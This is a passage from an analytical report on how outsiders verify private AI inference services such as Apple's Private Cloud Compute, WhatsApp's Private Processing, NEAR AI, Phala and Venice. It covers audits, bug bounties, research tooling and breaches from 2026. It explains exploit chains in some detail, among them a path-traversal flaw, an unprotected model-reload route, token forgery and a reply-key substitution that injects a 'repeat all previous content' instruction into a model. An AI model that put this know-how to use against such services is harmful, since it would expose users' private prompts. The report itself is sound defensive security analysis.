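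Audit reports also appear well after the work. Both WhatsApp reports are dated 26 August 2025. NCC Group posted its report the next day, and Trail of Bits lists its own under August 2025, although its April 2026 article calls the audit "now-public", which makes the release sound recent. heise online had already linked to both reports when it covered the launch of WhatsApp's writing assistant. The public therefore waited almost six months after Trail of Bits' main review, and about three months after its last full visit to check fixes. The report on Google's service is dated 8 November 2025, and NCC Group published it on 11 November, about two months after the detailed work ended.

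## Research environments and bug bounties

Apple has not published a code audit of Private Cloud Compute like the audits of Meta's and Google's services. It relies more on outside researchers, giving them tools to run the service's software and offering rewards for finding serious flaws. An audit ends on a fixed date, but researchers with these tools can examine every new release. They have no obligation to do so, however, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many do.

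### Running a release on a Mac

Apple's Virtual Research Environment is a research environment, a set of tools that lets outsiders run, probe and debug an operator's release on a machine they control. A researcher can use it to do the following, according to Apple:

1. List the releases in the transparency log and choose one.
2. Check that the log is consistent, meaning that Apple has added entries without changing or removing old ones.
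3. Download the release's binaries and inspect them.
4. Boot the release in a virtual machine on the Mac.
5. Send requests to a demonstration model and watch how the software handles them.
6. Modify the software or attach a debugger, which can pause a program and show what it holds in memory.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a revision of Apple's security guide on 7 July 2026. The contents list it captured includes a chapter on a "research variant" of the software, for deeper investigation. Another chapter covers "shadow tunneling", in which a researcher replaces one of the service's applications with a program they control. The researcher can then make that program misbehave and see how the rest of the system responds, much as Trail of Bits did when it fed bad input to Meta's software.

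Husain and Nguyen (2026) point out in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that researchers can also install their own software packages in the environment, grant programs extra permissions and change security settings. Researchers cannot run their own programs on the servers that handle users' requests.

A debugger matters because a program may keep data that does not show in its output. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two small image-processing servers of their own, which imitated Apple's attestation and log checks. Both servers passed every check and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph. From that data, the researchers reconstructed a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph almost perfectly. They do not suggest that Apple does this. A researcher who only compared the servers' replies would have found no difference,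 but could have found the retained data by watching the programs' memory and files.

### What a Mac cannot show

Most of the programs in the environment run exactly as they do in Apple's data centres, but the models and the layers beneath the programs differ. Apple does not list the flaws that these differences might hide, though some can be inferred from the design.

| In the research environment | Flaws it could hide |
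|---|---|
| A kernel and boot process adapted for a virtual machine | Errors in code that runs only on Apple's server hardware |
| A virtual Secure Enclave, the security processor | Flaws in the physical chip or in how it protects its keys |
| Graphics work passed to the Mac's own graphics system | Data left behind in a server's graphics hardware between requests |
| Demonstration models | Private details that only the production models would put in a tool request |
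| One machine with settings the researcher can change | Wrong settings in production, or faults in the systems around the server |

Researchers in Germany tested the live service and found an example of the problem in the last row. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, altered the access tokens that a Mac sends with its requests. Each device holds a long-lived token that shows it may use the service, and exchanges that token for batches of one-time tokens. A request carries one token of each kind.

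The team overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, and Apple's servers still accepted it. Apple's published source code contains a check that should have rejected the token, but the check seemed to be switched off. Anyone who had read only the source would have misjudged the live service. The immediate harm was small, because an attacker would still need valid one-time tokens. But Apple may later use the long-lived token to block abusers, and an attacker could get around that block if the servers still didn't check the signature.

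Testing the live service is awkward because Apple designed it for its own apps. To send custom requests, Dittmar and colleagues had to disable two of macOS's main security features. They could make about 1,000 requests with one long-lived token before reaching a daily limit. In one case, 400 consecutive requests a day triggered a block lasting one to two months. The team got around the limits by collecting tokens from several devices in its laboratory.

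The research environment can also make a flaw look more dangerous than it is. Researchers control everything their virtual machine receives, including settings that come from Apple's systems in production. To judge the risk to users, they have to work out whether a real attacker could supply the same input.

### Live servers in Google's data centres

The part of the service that runs on Google Cloud needs a different kind of research access, because a Mac has none of the relevant hardware. When Apple announced the expansion on 8 June 2026, it promised access to live servers in a "research mode" for this part.

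Access to live servers would remove several of the differences in the table. Researchers could test the real firmware and graphics chips, and the way the attestation combines evidence from different vendors. Apple would have to keep these machines separate from those that serve users, since a researcher who can debug a server can read what it processes.

Access to the live servers will run through the bounty programme. Anyone with a suitable Mac can use the existing environment without asking, but Apple will presumably have to choose who gets time on a limited number of servers. Apple promised "the same depth of access" as before, but that promise doesn't cover how many researchers will get it.

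Apple left the details for later in the year, and the guide's table of contents, as captured by ConductAtlas that summer, listed several chapters on the Mac environment but none on Google Cloud. So Apple began moving users' requests to Google's data centres before its guide explained how outsiders could test the software there.

### What Apple pays for

Apple added Private Cloud Compute to its bounty programme, Apple Security Bounty, in October 2024. The rewards depend on what an attacker could do and from where.

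| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that gets users' request data, or sensitive information about requests, out of the protected system | $250,000 |
| The same kind of access from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
| A way to run code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
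| Accidental disclosure of data through a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

A privileged network position means control over part of the network that the servers depend on. To gain that control, an attacker would usually need to work for the operator or have already broken into its systems. Apple will also consider flaws outside these categories if they have a significant impact. It sets each reward according to the quality of the report, the proof that an attack works and the effect on users.

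The lowest maximum reward is for accidental disclosure, the danger Apple cited in 2024 to explain why researchers need access to the software. Braz and colleagues' experiment showed that such mistakes are also easy to miss. A bounty hunter who chose targets by reward alone would look for them last, even though careless logging could expose many more users than a difficult attack on one server.

Apple had changed its bounty programme by August 2026. In *Security Bite*, a column on the news site 9to5Mac, Waichulis (2026) called the changes "baffling" but wrote that they finally made sense. The column begins with the large number of fixes in Apple's July updates, many of which Apple credited to Claude, Codex and other AI tools and laboratories. If AI makes minor flaws easier to find, a company has reason to pay less for them or to demand better proof. The reward described below matches one of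 the 2024 maximums, so Apple was probably still using at least that category when it set the amount.

### A flaw in the code that sets up servers

Drinor Selmanaj won that reward for a flaw listed as CVE-2026-20685 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies Selmanaj as the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry.

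The flaw was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a server starts. It reads the server's configuration, then downloads, unpacks and installs the packages that contain the rest of the software. It runs as root, before the services that enforce many of the system's protections have started.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains the cause. An archive contains a name for each file, and the name can include instructions to move up to a parent folder. When darwin-init unpacked common types of archive, it added each name to the path of the intended folder without checking that the result was still inside that folder. A malicious archive could place files elsewhere on the server. The library that Apple used for unpacking has options that guard against this, but Apple's code did not turn them on.

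Two other checks could have stopped the attack. Apple's code called a function that was supposed to validate each package's configuration, but in the published source that function was empty. The configuration could also include a hash of each package, which would have exposed a substitute, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who controlled the configuration could leave it out.

An attacker would have had to control what a server received as it started, so an ordinary user could not have exploited the flaw by sending a prompt. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official catalogue entry, specifies an attacker in a privileged network position, which points to an insider or to someone who had already broken into Apple's internal network.

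Selmanaj used the flaw to reconfigure splunkloggingd, Apple's log filter, and redirect the logs to another machine. *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, published by Cyber Security News, reports that the logs showed which app had made each test request, the type of work involved, the length of the prompt and how quickly the model replied. It does not mention the text of any prompt. Still, a prompt's length and the app it came from are information about a user's request, and comments in Apple's source code reportedly marked some of these details as unsuitable for public logs.

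The attestation would not have warned anyone, because it covered the approved software but not the files on the server's writable disk that could change how the software behaved. Trail of Bits had found the same kind of gap in WhatsApp's service a year earlier. Apple and Meta designed their systems separately and on different hardware, so reviewers of other attested services would do well to check for unmeasured settings early.

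Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. The catalogue entry attributes the fix to "improved validation" of file paths and mentions no change to what the attestation covers. If the attestation still leaves out those files, anyone who found another way to write to the disk could hide changes there again.

Selmanaj's $150,000 was the maximum bounty for getting request data out of the protected system from a privileged network position. The flaw's severity score, 6.5 out of 10, makes it look less serious. Cyber Security News attributes that score to Apple, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), a copy of the record in another vulnerability database, shows that it came from a secondary source. The score is based on the flaw having no effect on the system's integrity, although Selmanaj had written files as root. If the impact on integrity is rated high and everything else is unchanged, the standard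 formula gives 8.1. Comparing services by such scores therefore requires checking what the scorer assumed.

### How long the flaw was open to view

Apple created its source repository on 24 October 2024, and the catalogue entry for the flaw became public on 18 May 2026. Selmanaj must have reported it before then, so the source had been public for less than 19 months at the time of the report.

The time could be much shorter. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) shows that Apple reserved the catalogue number on 11 November 2025, but companies often reserve numbers in batches before they know which flaws will need them. Apple did not name darwin-init among the projects whose source code it released in October 2024, so it may have released that code later. But researchers could download the program's binary from the start, and the catalogue lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected.

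An empty validation function is one of the easiest flaws to see in source code, but a reader might still have passed over it, assuming that another part of the system made the check. Selmanaj found the flaw through the research environment, which made it possible to test whether anything else would stop the attack. Reading the source code alone would not have proved that the missing check mattered.

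All of Selmanaj's tests took place in the research environment, so they do not show whether an attacker could have reached the equivalent input on a production server. They also do not suggest that anyone used the flaw against real users.

### Other findings in Apple's service

The flaw Selmanaj found appears to be the only one in the server software that earned a reward and has a detailed public account. University researchers have found several other flaws in the access token system.

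Besides the unchecked signature, Dittmar and colleagues found they could use the same one-time token for two to five requests. They could also combine a long-lived token from one Mac with one-time tokens from another, although Apple's documentation said the service verified that the two belonged together. Each one-time token also contains a value that links it to the device's long-lived token, which weakens anonymity because someone who held that value and both tokens could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request.

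The team reported these problems to Apple before submitting its paper. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. The paper does not mention a reward or a catalogue number. Apple may have judged the risk small because none of the weaknesses exposed a prompt. But the reports did not lead to a catalogue entry, so anyone who counted only those entries would have missed them.

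*Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at Ohio State University, describes practical attacks for stealing the tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*, the team showed on macOS 26.0 that an attacker could take tokens from one device and use them on another. This lets a thief use the service as if from the victim's device, which is a different problem from reading the victim's requests.

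Academics also publish reassuring results, which bounty hunters have little reason to do. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, apart from the differences in the tokens, and that replies did not depend on a user's earlier requests. Such replies are what one would expect if the servers keep nothing, but they do not prove it, since Husain and Nguyen's second server retained images without changing its replies.

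### Meta's and Google's programmes

Meta's bug bounty programme covers Private Processing, with separate payout guidelines. Access to test the system is by invitation, so few people can compete for the rewards. Other researchers can still examine the WhatsApp app and the open-source components, but they cannot test the server images the way Selmanaj tested Apple's.

Google's technical brief on Private AI Compute refers researchers to the company's vulnerability reward programme. The service currently has no equivalent of Apple's research environment, so researchers would have to look for flaws in the published session library or in a phone's behaviour.

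In November 2026 Google introduced a $250,000 reward for design flaws in its cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). Private AI Compute runs on Google's internal systems, so a flaw there may not qualify. The reward could still help Apple's users, because part of Apple's service runs on Google Cloud. A researcher who found a flaw affecting that service might have to decide whether to tell Google or Apple first.

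There appears to be no public account of a reward for a flaw in Private Processing or Private AI Compute. Both companies' bounty programmes also cover many other products, so their total payments would not show how much attention these services receive.

### How bounty hunters divide their time

Research on ordinary bounty programmes gives some idea of how many people might search an attested service for flaws, and for how long. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with bounty hunters. They found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly after each success. A company would have to raise its rewards very steeply to offset this, so hunters have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws remain.

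A company benefits when many people hunt for bugs, as Linus's Law suggests, but each hunter would prefer fewer competitors, because usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, also used data from HackerOne and, like the earlier study, found that programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged. Unlike that study, they found that the arrival of new programmes did not significantly reduce the number of reports that existing ones received. Raising rewards by 10% brought only about 1 to 2% more valid reports, and doubling them would bring about 7 to 15% more if the same relationship held for larger changes.

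Money is only part of what attracts bug hunters. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), hunters said the most important benefits were rewards and the chance to learn. When choosing between programmes, they cared most about the range of things they were allowed to test. Their biggest complaints were about communication, such as companies that did not reply or that disputed a report.

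Apple has faced that complaint. ZURB's *Apple's Private Relay leaked the IP address it was paid to hide* describes how a researcher named Mysk published a flaw in another Apple privacy product without reporting it to Apple first. Mysk said this was because earlier reports had led to "months of delays" and to Apple denying that the problems mattered. This is one person's account, at second hand, but if other researchers have had similar experiences, some will spend their time elsewhere.

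These studies mostly cover websites and apps, where a skilled person can find a simple flaw in an afternoon. Searching Apple's server software takes longer, because the hunter must first learn how an unfamiliar operating system starts, updates and attests itself. Suppose a month of this work has a 5% chance of winning $150,000. It would pay $7,500 on average, but nothing 19 times out of 20. People with a salary, such as academics and security company employees, can bear that risk more easily than people who live on bounties. Selmanaj did the work as part of Sentry's research programme, and the token studies came from universities.

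Interest in Private Cloud Compute has probably fallen since Apple opened the programme in 2024, judging by the evidence from HackerOne. New code may bring some of it back, since each added feature may contain new mistakes for bug hunters to find. The Google Cloud version should have a similar effect once researchers can test it. AI tools may matter more than either, because they reduce the time a person must spend before finding anything.

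### What a short list of findings means

Two years after Apple opened its research environment, the service has few published flaws. This could mean that the code is secure, that few people have searched it, or that people have found flaws that haven't been made public. The invented figures below show how each explanation could lead to a single published finding.

| Explanation | Flaws at the start | Share found | Share of those made public | Published findings | Flaws nobody has found |
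|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 2 | 50% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Few searchers | 20 | 5% | 100% | 1 | 19 |
| Undisclosed reports | 10 | 50% | 20% | 1 | 5 |

Users are in very different positions in these three cases, but an outsider who sees only the published finding cannot tell them apart.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Apple designed the service to have few ways in, and a maximum reward of $1 million gives skilled people a reason to look for them. But some of those who download Apple's releases are not looking for privacy flaws. For *Apple plans M5-based Private Cloud Compute architecture for Apple Intelligence*, 9to5Mac used one release to learn which chips Apple was putting in its servers. Dittmar and colleagues note that others have adapted the research environment to run a virtual iPhone. Download figures would therefore overstate the number of people checking Apple's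 promises.

A report may stay undisclosed if the company fixes the flaw without describing it, rejects the report or settles it by changing the documentation. A finder may also keep quiet, since someone who discovers a way to read private AI requests could sell it or use it. Finders have the most reason to hide the most valuable flaws.

Operators could help outsiders distinguish these cases by publishing how many reports they receive and accept each year, and how many people have used the research tools. The number of duplicate reports would be especially useful, because outsiders could use it to estimate how many flaws remain, as with the overlap between Meta's two audits.

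## Volunteer reviews of openly published services, and the attacks of November 2026

NEAR AI and Phala publish far more of their code than Apple or Meta does, and the reseller Venice builds its encrypted chats on NEAR AI and Phala's work. All three depend mainly on volunteers to find flaws. In November 2026 an attacker broke into a NEAR AI server running software that volunteers had been reviewing for months. The same month, a security company's experiment exposed a breach at Phala, and a researcher reported a flaw in Venice's encryption that four earlier reviews had missed.

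Miller's article is the fullest account of how these events relate to the earlier reviews. Miller also wrote one of the four reviews that missed the Venice flaw, and that review is a case study in a public guide to such audits that Miller keeps on GitHub. Miller had little to gain by admitting the miss, so the admission is easy to believe. Miller's wider complaint, that auditing in this field is too ad hoc, needs a little more caution because it favours the kind of work Miller does.

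### What teemoon found at NEAR AI

Users of Teemoon's Android app send their prompts to NEAR AI's servers, so Teemoon has a commercial reason to inspect NEAR AI's software, even though it doesn't sell reviews. By November it had reviewed dozens of software images.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Teemoon begins publishing a review of every NEAR AI image |
| August | Teemoon notes that SGLang's control routes require no password |
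| September | Teemoon notes that only NEAR AI's proxy stands between those routes and outside requests |
| 6 to 8 November | An attacker gets a request past the proxy and runs code on a server |
| 9 November | NEAR AI publishes its incident report |

A control route is an address on the model server that administrators use to manage it. One of SGLang's control routes replaces the model's weights while the server is running. When this route rebuilds the data it receives, it can run part of that data as code, so anyone who can reach the route can take over the program. SGLang's developers intended operators to protect the route with an administrator password, but NEAR AI's configuration files never set one.

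An outside request still had to get past NEAR AI's proxy, which decrypts each prompt and sends it to the model server, but a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

The attack depended on the lack of a password, the dangerous route and the faulty proxy. Teemoon had found that no password was set and had worked out that the proxy was the only remaining barrier. A password set by NEAR AI in August should have stopped the attack, even though nobody had yet found the other two weaknesses. Teemoon's published findings were therefore enough to prevent the break-in, though they didn't show how urgent the problem was.

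A missing password looks serious on a route that can run code, because a single mistake in the proxy then gives an attacker control of the server. It looks like a minor lapse if the reviewer knows only that outsiders cannot reach the route. To discover the danger, teemoon would have had to work out what each control route did with its input and then try to get a request past the proxy. On its incident page, which Miller quotes, teemoon admits that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain".

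The way teemoon organised the work may have contributed. Its public repository has a separate review for each image, which works well for checking what changed in a release, but the attack depended on how two programs and a configuration file behaved together. A reviewer could have tested that by running the proxy and SGLang side by side and sending control requests from outside, much as Trail of Bits deliberately gave Meta's components bad input.

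### Whether the warning reached NEAR AI

It is unclear whether anyone at NEAR AI read teemoon's warning. Teemoon published it in a public file, but the file was easy to overlook among dozens of others, and NEAR AI's incident report mentions no earlier warning. The company's engineers may never have seen it, or they may have read it and decided that the proxy was enough protection. There is also no public evidence that the attacker learned of the open routes from teemoon's reviews, although anyone could read them.

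NEAR AI's report attributes the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang and does not mention the missing password or the bug in the proxy. By Miller's account, two of the three weaknesses were NEAR AI's own. Outsiders can establish this from the public configuration files and the public record of later changes to them, so openness helped explain the attack, though it did not prevent it.

The two accounts also differ on dates. Miller places the attack between 6 and 8 November, and the file name of teemoon's incident page contains the date 6 November. NEAR AI gives no date for the first intrusion and names only 8 November as a day when the attacker could have watched requests. It may have evidence that the attacker could not see requests earlier, but it has not published any, so someone who sent a confidential prompt on 7 November cannot check whether it was exposed.

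All the thefts NEAR AI has confirmed took place outside the TEE. From the first server, the attacker reached a system behind Private Chat, a discontinued product, and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use a TEE. A TEE protects the software inside it from the rest of the company's network, but it does not stop an attacker who has taken over that software from reaching other systems. People who review only the attested images will not see what else a compromised server can reach.

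The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) lists several questions that NEAR AI had left unanswered. The company contacted the people whose account details or agents the attacker had reached, and told everyone else that they did not need to do anything. It did not say whether it had contacted people whose requests passed through the server on 8 November. A service that keeps no record of confidential requests might not know who those people were.

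Some of them may not have known that they were using NEAR AI. The browser maker Brave runs some chats with its Leo assistant on NEAR AI's protected machines, using the model GLM 5.3 Flash. NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats. The configuration file that Miller cites as evidence of the missing password is for GLM 5.3 Flash, so the server may have handled some of them, but the file does not prove that it did.

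Other companies that use SGLang also lack information. NEAR AI reported the flaw to the project, but as of 10 November it had not given a catalogue number, the affected versions or the status of a fix. These companies could still protect themselves by setting the password.

NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers. It also promised to analyse the model-serving software and the services around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself, which suggests that it had not done so before.

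### How planted secrets exposed misuse

NEAR AI detected its own intruder, while an experiment that required no access to anyone's code revealed Phala's breach. Moore (2026) reported the results for Dragos, an industrial security company, in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November.

Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each contained a canary, a fake secret that reveals when someone tries to use it. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists four kinds: access keys for an empty Amazon cloud account, passwords for remote logins, unique web links and references to private code repositories. Each canary went into only one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems where anyone would have to try it, so the team could trace any attempt to the prompt it came from.

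*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three providers showed signs of leaking customers' data, and that none of them knew until the researchers told them. At one, an intruder took every test request during a few short periods and tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts after answering them. The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, according to Faisal's *OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

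The retention setting could not have stopped these thefts, because an intruder on the server can copy a prompt before the provider deletes it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the same point: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

Some of the other leaks involved no break-in. In one marketplace, where each request goes to the cheapest reseller, sellers could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. Individuals on home internet connections seemed to be the ones trying the canaries from there. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

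Opening a link from a private prompt is weaker evidence of theft than trying to log in with a key from one. Security software also opens links, while a login attempt has no such innocent explanation. The Chinese company MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically visited some of them. It switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed, and found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

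Canaries and code review find different problems. A canary can reveal a theft at a company that publishes nothing, and it tests the servers that are actually running. But it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has exploited, or a thief who reads prompts but doesn't use the keys. Moore's count of three is therefore a minimum, and a provider that passed the test could still have been leaking. If a provider forwards requests to another company, the canary may have leaked after it left the provider.

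### What OpenRouter did

Many of these requests reach providers through OpenRouter, which gives developers a single connection to many AI models. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It had also withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the entry points that providers offer for particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. The researchers found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

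OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to keep testing providers, and the 125 endpoints must pass a check before they regain their status. OpenRouter also plans technical checks on whether providers forward requests to third parties, according to *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed. Miller, relying on a post on X, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. These may not be the three that Moore found breached, because Dragos named nobody and OpenRouter acted on its own investigations. Atlas Cloud, for instance, resells MiniMax's models and has warned customers who used three of them to treat any secret they sent as exposed. Another provider, Together, disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July but is not on Miller's list.

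### Phala's server in bypass mode

The Phala server that the attacker reached through the monitoring dashboard was running in a developer bypass mode, which programmers use to test software without its normal protections. Phala sells only TEE-based inference, so it should have been harder to steal prompts from than the other providers. Miller judges that a TEE, properly used, should have stopped the attack.

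A more careful review of Phala's published code would not have caught this problem, because the server was not operating as the published design intended. To catch it, someone had to examine the attestations of the machines in use, or notice that a machine could not produce a proper one. Requests kept arriving, so whatever sent them apparently did not insist on that check.

Miller says Steve Phillips had already reported similar problems, and links to an entry in the gateway software's public issue tracker. Developers normally watch their own issue tracker, so this warning was more likely to reach them than a file in teemoon's repository. But "similar" could mean the same setting on the same server or a related mistake elsewhere. Phala may have ignored the report, or fixed the case Phillips described without checking its other machines.

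Phala had also been attacked earlier in the year. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in its cloud service that let an attacker change some customers' CVMs and add a malicious script that ran before launch. The script may have read decrypted settings, which often include customers' passwords and keys. The *Post-Mortem* (2026) dates the attack to 31 May and 1 June and states that the company reversed every unauthorised change. Like the November attack, it began in the systems that manage or monitor the protected machines.

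Phala lost most of its inference traffic because of the November breach. OpenRouter had been sending it about 40 to 75 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) each day, and sent none after 11 November. Operators therefore have a strong commercial reason to avoid a scandal, which supports an assumption of the deterrence argument. The traffic stopped eight days before Moore published and 11 days before OpenRouter's announcement. People who had used Phala through OpenRouter may not have known until then why it had stopped, or that they had anything to worry about.

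### The reply key at Venice

On 19 March 2026, Phala announced a partnership with Venice, which sells access to models that other companies run. In Venice's end-to-end encrypted mode, only the user's device and the protected machine should be able to read a conversation, even though every message passes through Venice's server.

The flaw was in how the machine learned where to send its answer:

1. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it.
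2. The device also sends a public key, which the machine will use to encrypt the reply. This key travels in a header, a labelled field outside the encrypted part of the request.
3. Venice's server rewrites the header and forwards the request.
4. The machine decrypts the prompt, generates a reply and encrypts it with whatever key the header contains.

An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its server, could replace the user's key with their own and read the reply. They could presumably re-encrypt the reply with the user's real key and send it on, so the user would notice nothing. The attestation would still be valid, because the protected machine would be running exactly the published code.

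KTibow, the security researcher who reported the flaw, pointed out on 25 November that an attacker could read the user's side of the conversation as well as the replies. Venice or Phala could add an instruction telling the model to repeat all the previous content, which would then appear in the reply, encrypted with the attacker's key.

NEAR AI designed this message format, and Phala kept it as a legacy option. A safer format would put the reply key inside the encrypted part of the request, or give the machine another way to detect a substituted reply key, as WhatsApp can detect a substituted server key.

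Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without reporting the problem. Miller did one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, the founder of the hackerspace Paralelná Polis, did two. Bednar missed the flaw even though he had worked closely with the format when he built a program that runs on a user's computer and encrypts requests to Venice.

The necessary information was also public. Venice's documentation describes how its server rewrites the header, and the published code shows what the machine does with it. Each step works as designed, and a reviewer would see the danger only by asking what could happen if Venice itself were dishonest. End-to-end encryption is supposed to protect users even in that case.

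Unlike the earlier reviewers, KTibow was already interested in the companies in the middle, and writes a series of blog posts tracing which companies really run the models that AI services resell. That interest may be why the fifth review succeeded after four had failed, although one success is not enough to show it.

Venice does not appear to have replied publicly to KTibow's report. There also appears to be no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring because users could not easily have noticed.

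### Professional audits and bounties

Miller says that zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack is the only professional audit of these providers' software. dstack underlies the services of NEAR AI and Phala, and through them Venice's encrypted mode. But most of the November failures were in SGLang's settings, NEAR AI's proxy, Phala's dashboard and the message format that Venice uses, none of which an audit of the shared framework would normally examine. A customer who read only that a professional firm had audited the technology could easily have assumed that the audit covered them.

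The claim is plausible but hard for an outsider to confirm, because a company can commission an audit and keep the report private. It also applies only to this group of providers. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 audit of another company's private AI service. The auditors had access to the source code, and their scope included the app, server software, attestation, key management and the configuration of the underlying cloud systems.

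That scope covers the kinds of component that failed in November. The same team might still have missed the flaws at NEAR AI, Phala or Venice, since the two audits of WhatsApp's service each missed serious problems within their scope. But the people who examined NEAR AI's images and Venice's code chose their own subjects, and nobody was responsible for ensuring that someone reviewed the parts in between.

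Miller's second claim is that no private inference provider known to Miller has a bug bounty covering its service, though there may be programmes Miller has not heard of. Miller links to NEAR's page on HackenProof, a platform for bounty programmes, so a programme for other NEAR software seems to exist.

A bounty might have changed what happened to teemoon's finding. Bounty hunters have to report a flaw to the company to claim a reward, and they have a reason to show that it is serious, so one who noticed the missing password would probably have looked for a way to exploit it. The company would also have had to accept or reject the report, which would have left a record that it knew about the flaw. A bounty would have done less for Phala, where someone had already reported a similar problem without payment.

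### Where the reviews failed

A flaw can go unfixed because nobody reviews the code, because reviewers miss it, or because nobody acts on a warning. Even after a thorough review, the operator can run different code from what was reviewed.

| Failure | NEAR AI | Phala | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked | No; teemoon reviewed every image | Apparently not; Phillips had found similar problems | No; four reviews covered the code |
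| Reviewers did not recognise the flaw | In part; teemoon saw one weakness of three | Not for the problems that Phillips reported | Yes, in all four reviews |
| Nobody acted on a warning | Possibly; the password stayed unset, but NEAR AI may not have seen the warning | Possibly; similar problems had come up before | No known warning before KTibow's |
| The operator ran something other than the reviewed configuration | No; the published configuration was the vulnerable one | Yes; the server was in bypass mode | No |

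None of these is a clear case of code that nobody had read, though Heartbleed came closer to being one. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind might so have helped less than expected. NEAR AI needed a dependable way to receive warnings and someone to combine findings from several components. Phala needed a check that would take any server in the wrong mode out of service. At Venice, a fifth review did help, but four had already missed the flaw.

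This pattern may partly reflect how the cases were discovered. Flaws in code that nobody reads tend to stay unknown unless an attacker uses them and gets caught, so they are less likely to appear in a list like this one.

### Why three cases cannot give a failure rate

Estimating how often volunteer review fails requires knowing how many flaws the volunteers could have found and how many they caught. Teemoon published dozens of reviews, and some may have led NEAR AI to fix problems before anyone exploited them, but such successes are rarely reported in the news.

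The four failed reviews of Venice are also weak evidence of the reviewers' skill. If each review had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, all four would miss it one time in 16. The reviews were not fully independent, since one person did two of them.

Miller suggests that TEE providers are overrepresented among the companies OpenRouter removed, because they handle at most 0.5% of its roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Phala alone handled between 0.16% and 0.3%. But OpenRouter removes whole companies, so the number of TEE providers matters more than their share of traffic. If one provider in 20 used TEEs, three providers picked at random would include at least one that did about 14% of the time, so a single case could easily be chance.

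The cases also can't show that open services are less safe than closed ones. Outsiders know about the missing password because NEAR AI publishes its configuration files. If Apple or Meta had made the same mistake in a component outsiders cannot read and fixed it quietly, there would be no public incident to count.

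## Reviewer time against the pace of releases

Teemoon kept up with NEAR AI's software by reviewing every image from July 2026 onwards. Nobody appears to have published a similar series of reviews for Apple's, Meta's or Google's service. The two public audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing examined software from the first half of 2025. If Meta has released a new base image every week since the audit reports came out in August 2025, it has released more than 60 that neither firm has reported on. How far reviewers fall behind depends on how often the software changes, how long a review takes and when outsiders receive each release.

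### How often the software changes

Meta releases its base images weekly to include the latest Linux kernel updates, and each image expires within weeks. It updates its language models irregularly, so it lets phones accept a model for months.

Meta's log has 12 sections, which Meta calls namespaces, and each can change separately. Two hold base images, one for the orchestrator, which receives a user's request and coordinates the work, and one for the predictor, which runs the model. If both follow the weekly schedule, a reviewer gets two new images a week, though they probably share most of their code. Other namespaces hold the application containers, the models and the system prompts.

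Three namespaces seem to hold data that could change the service's behavior without changing its programs: thresholds for integrity checks, an integrity database and a list of trending topics. None of them clearly fits the five types of artifact that Meta describes, so it is unclear whether researchers can inspect them.

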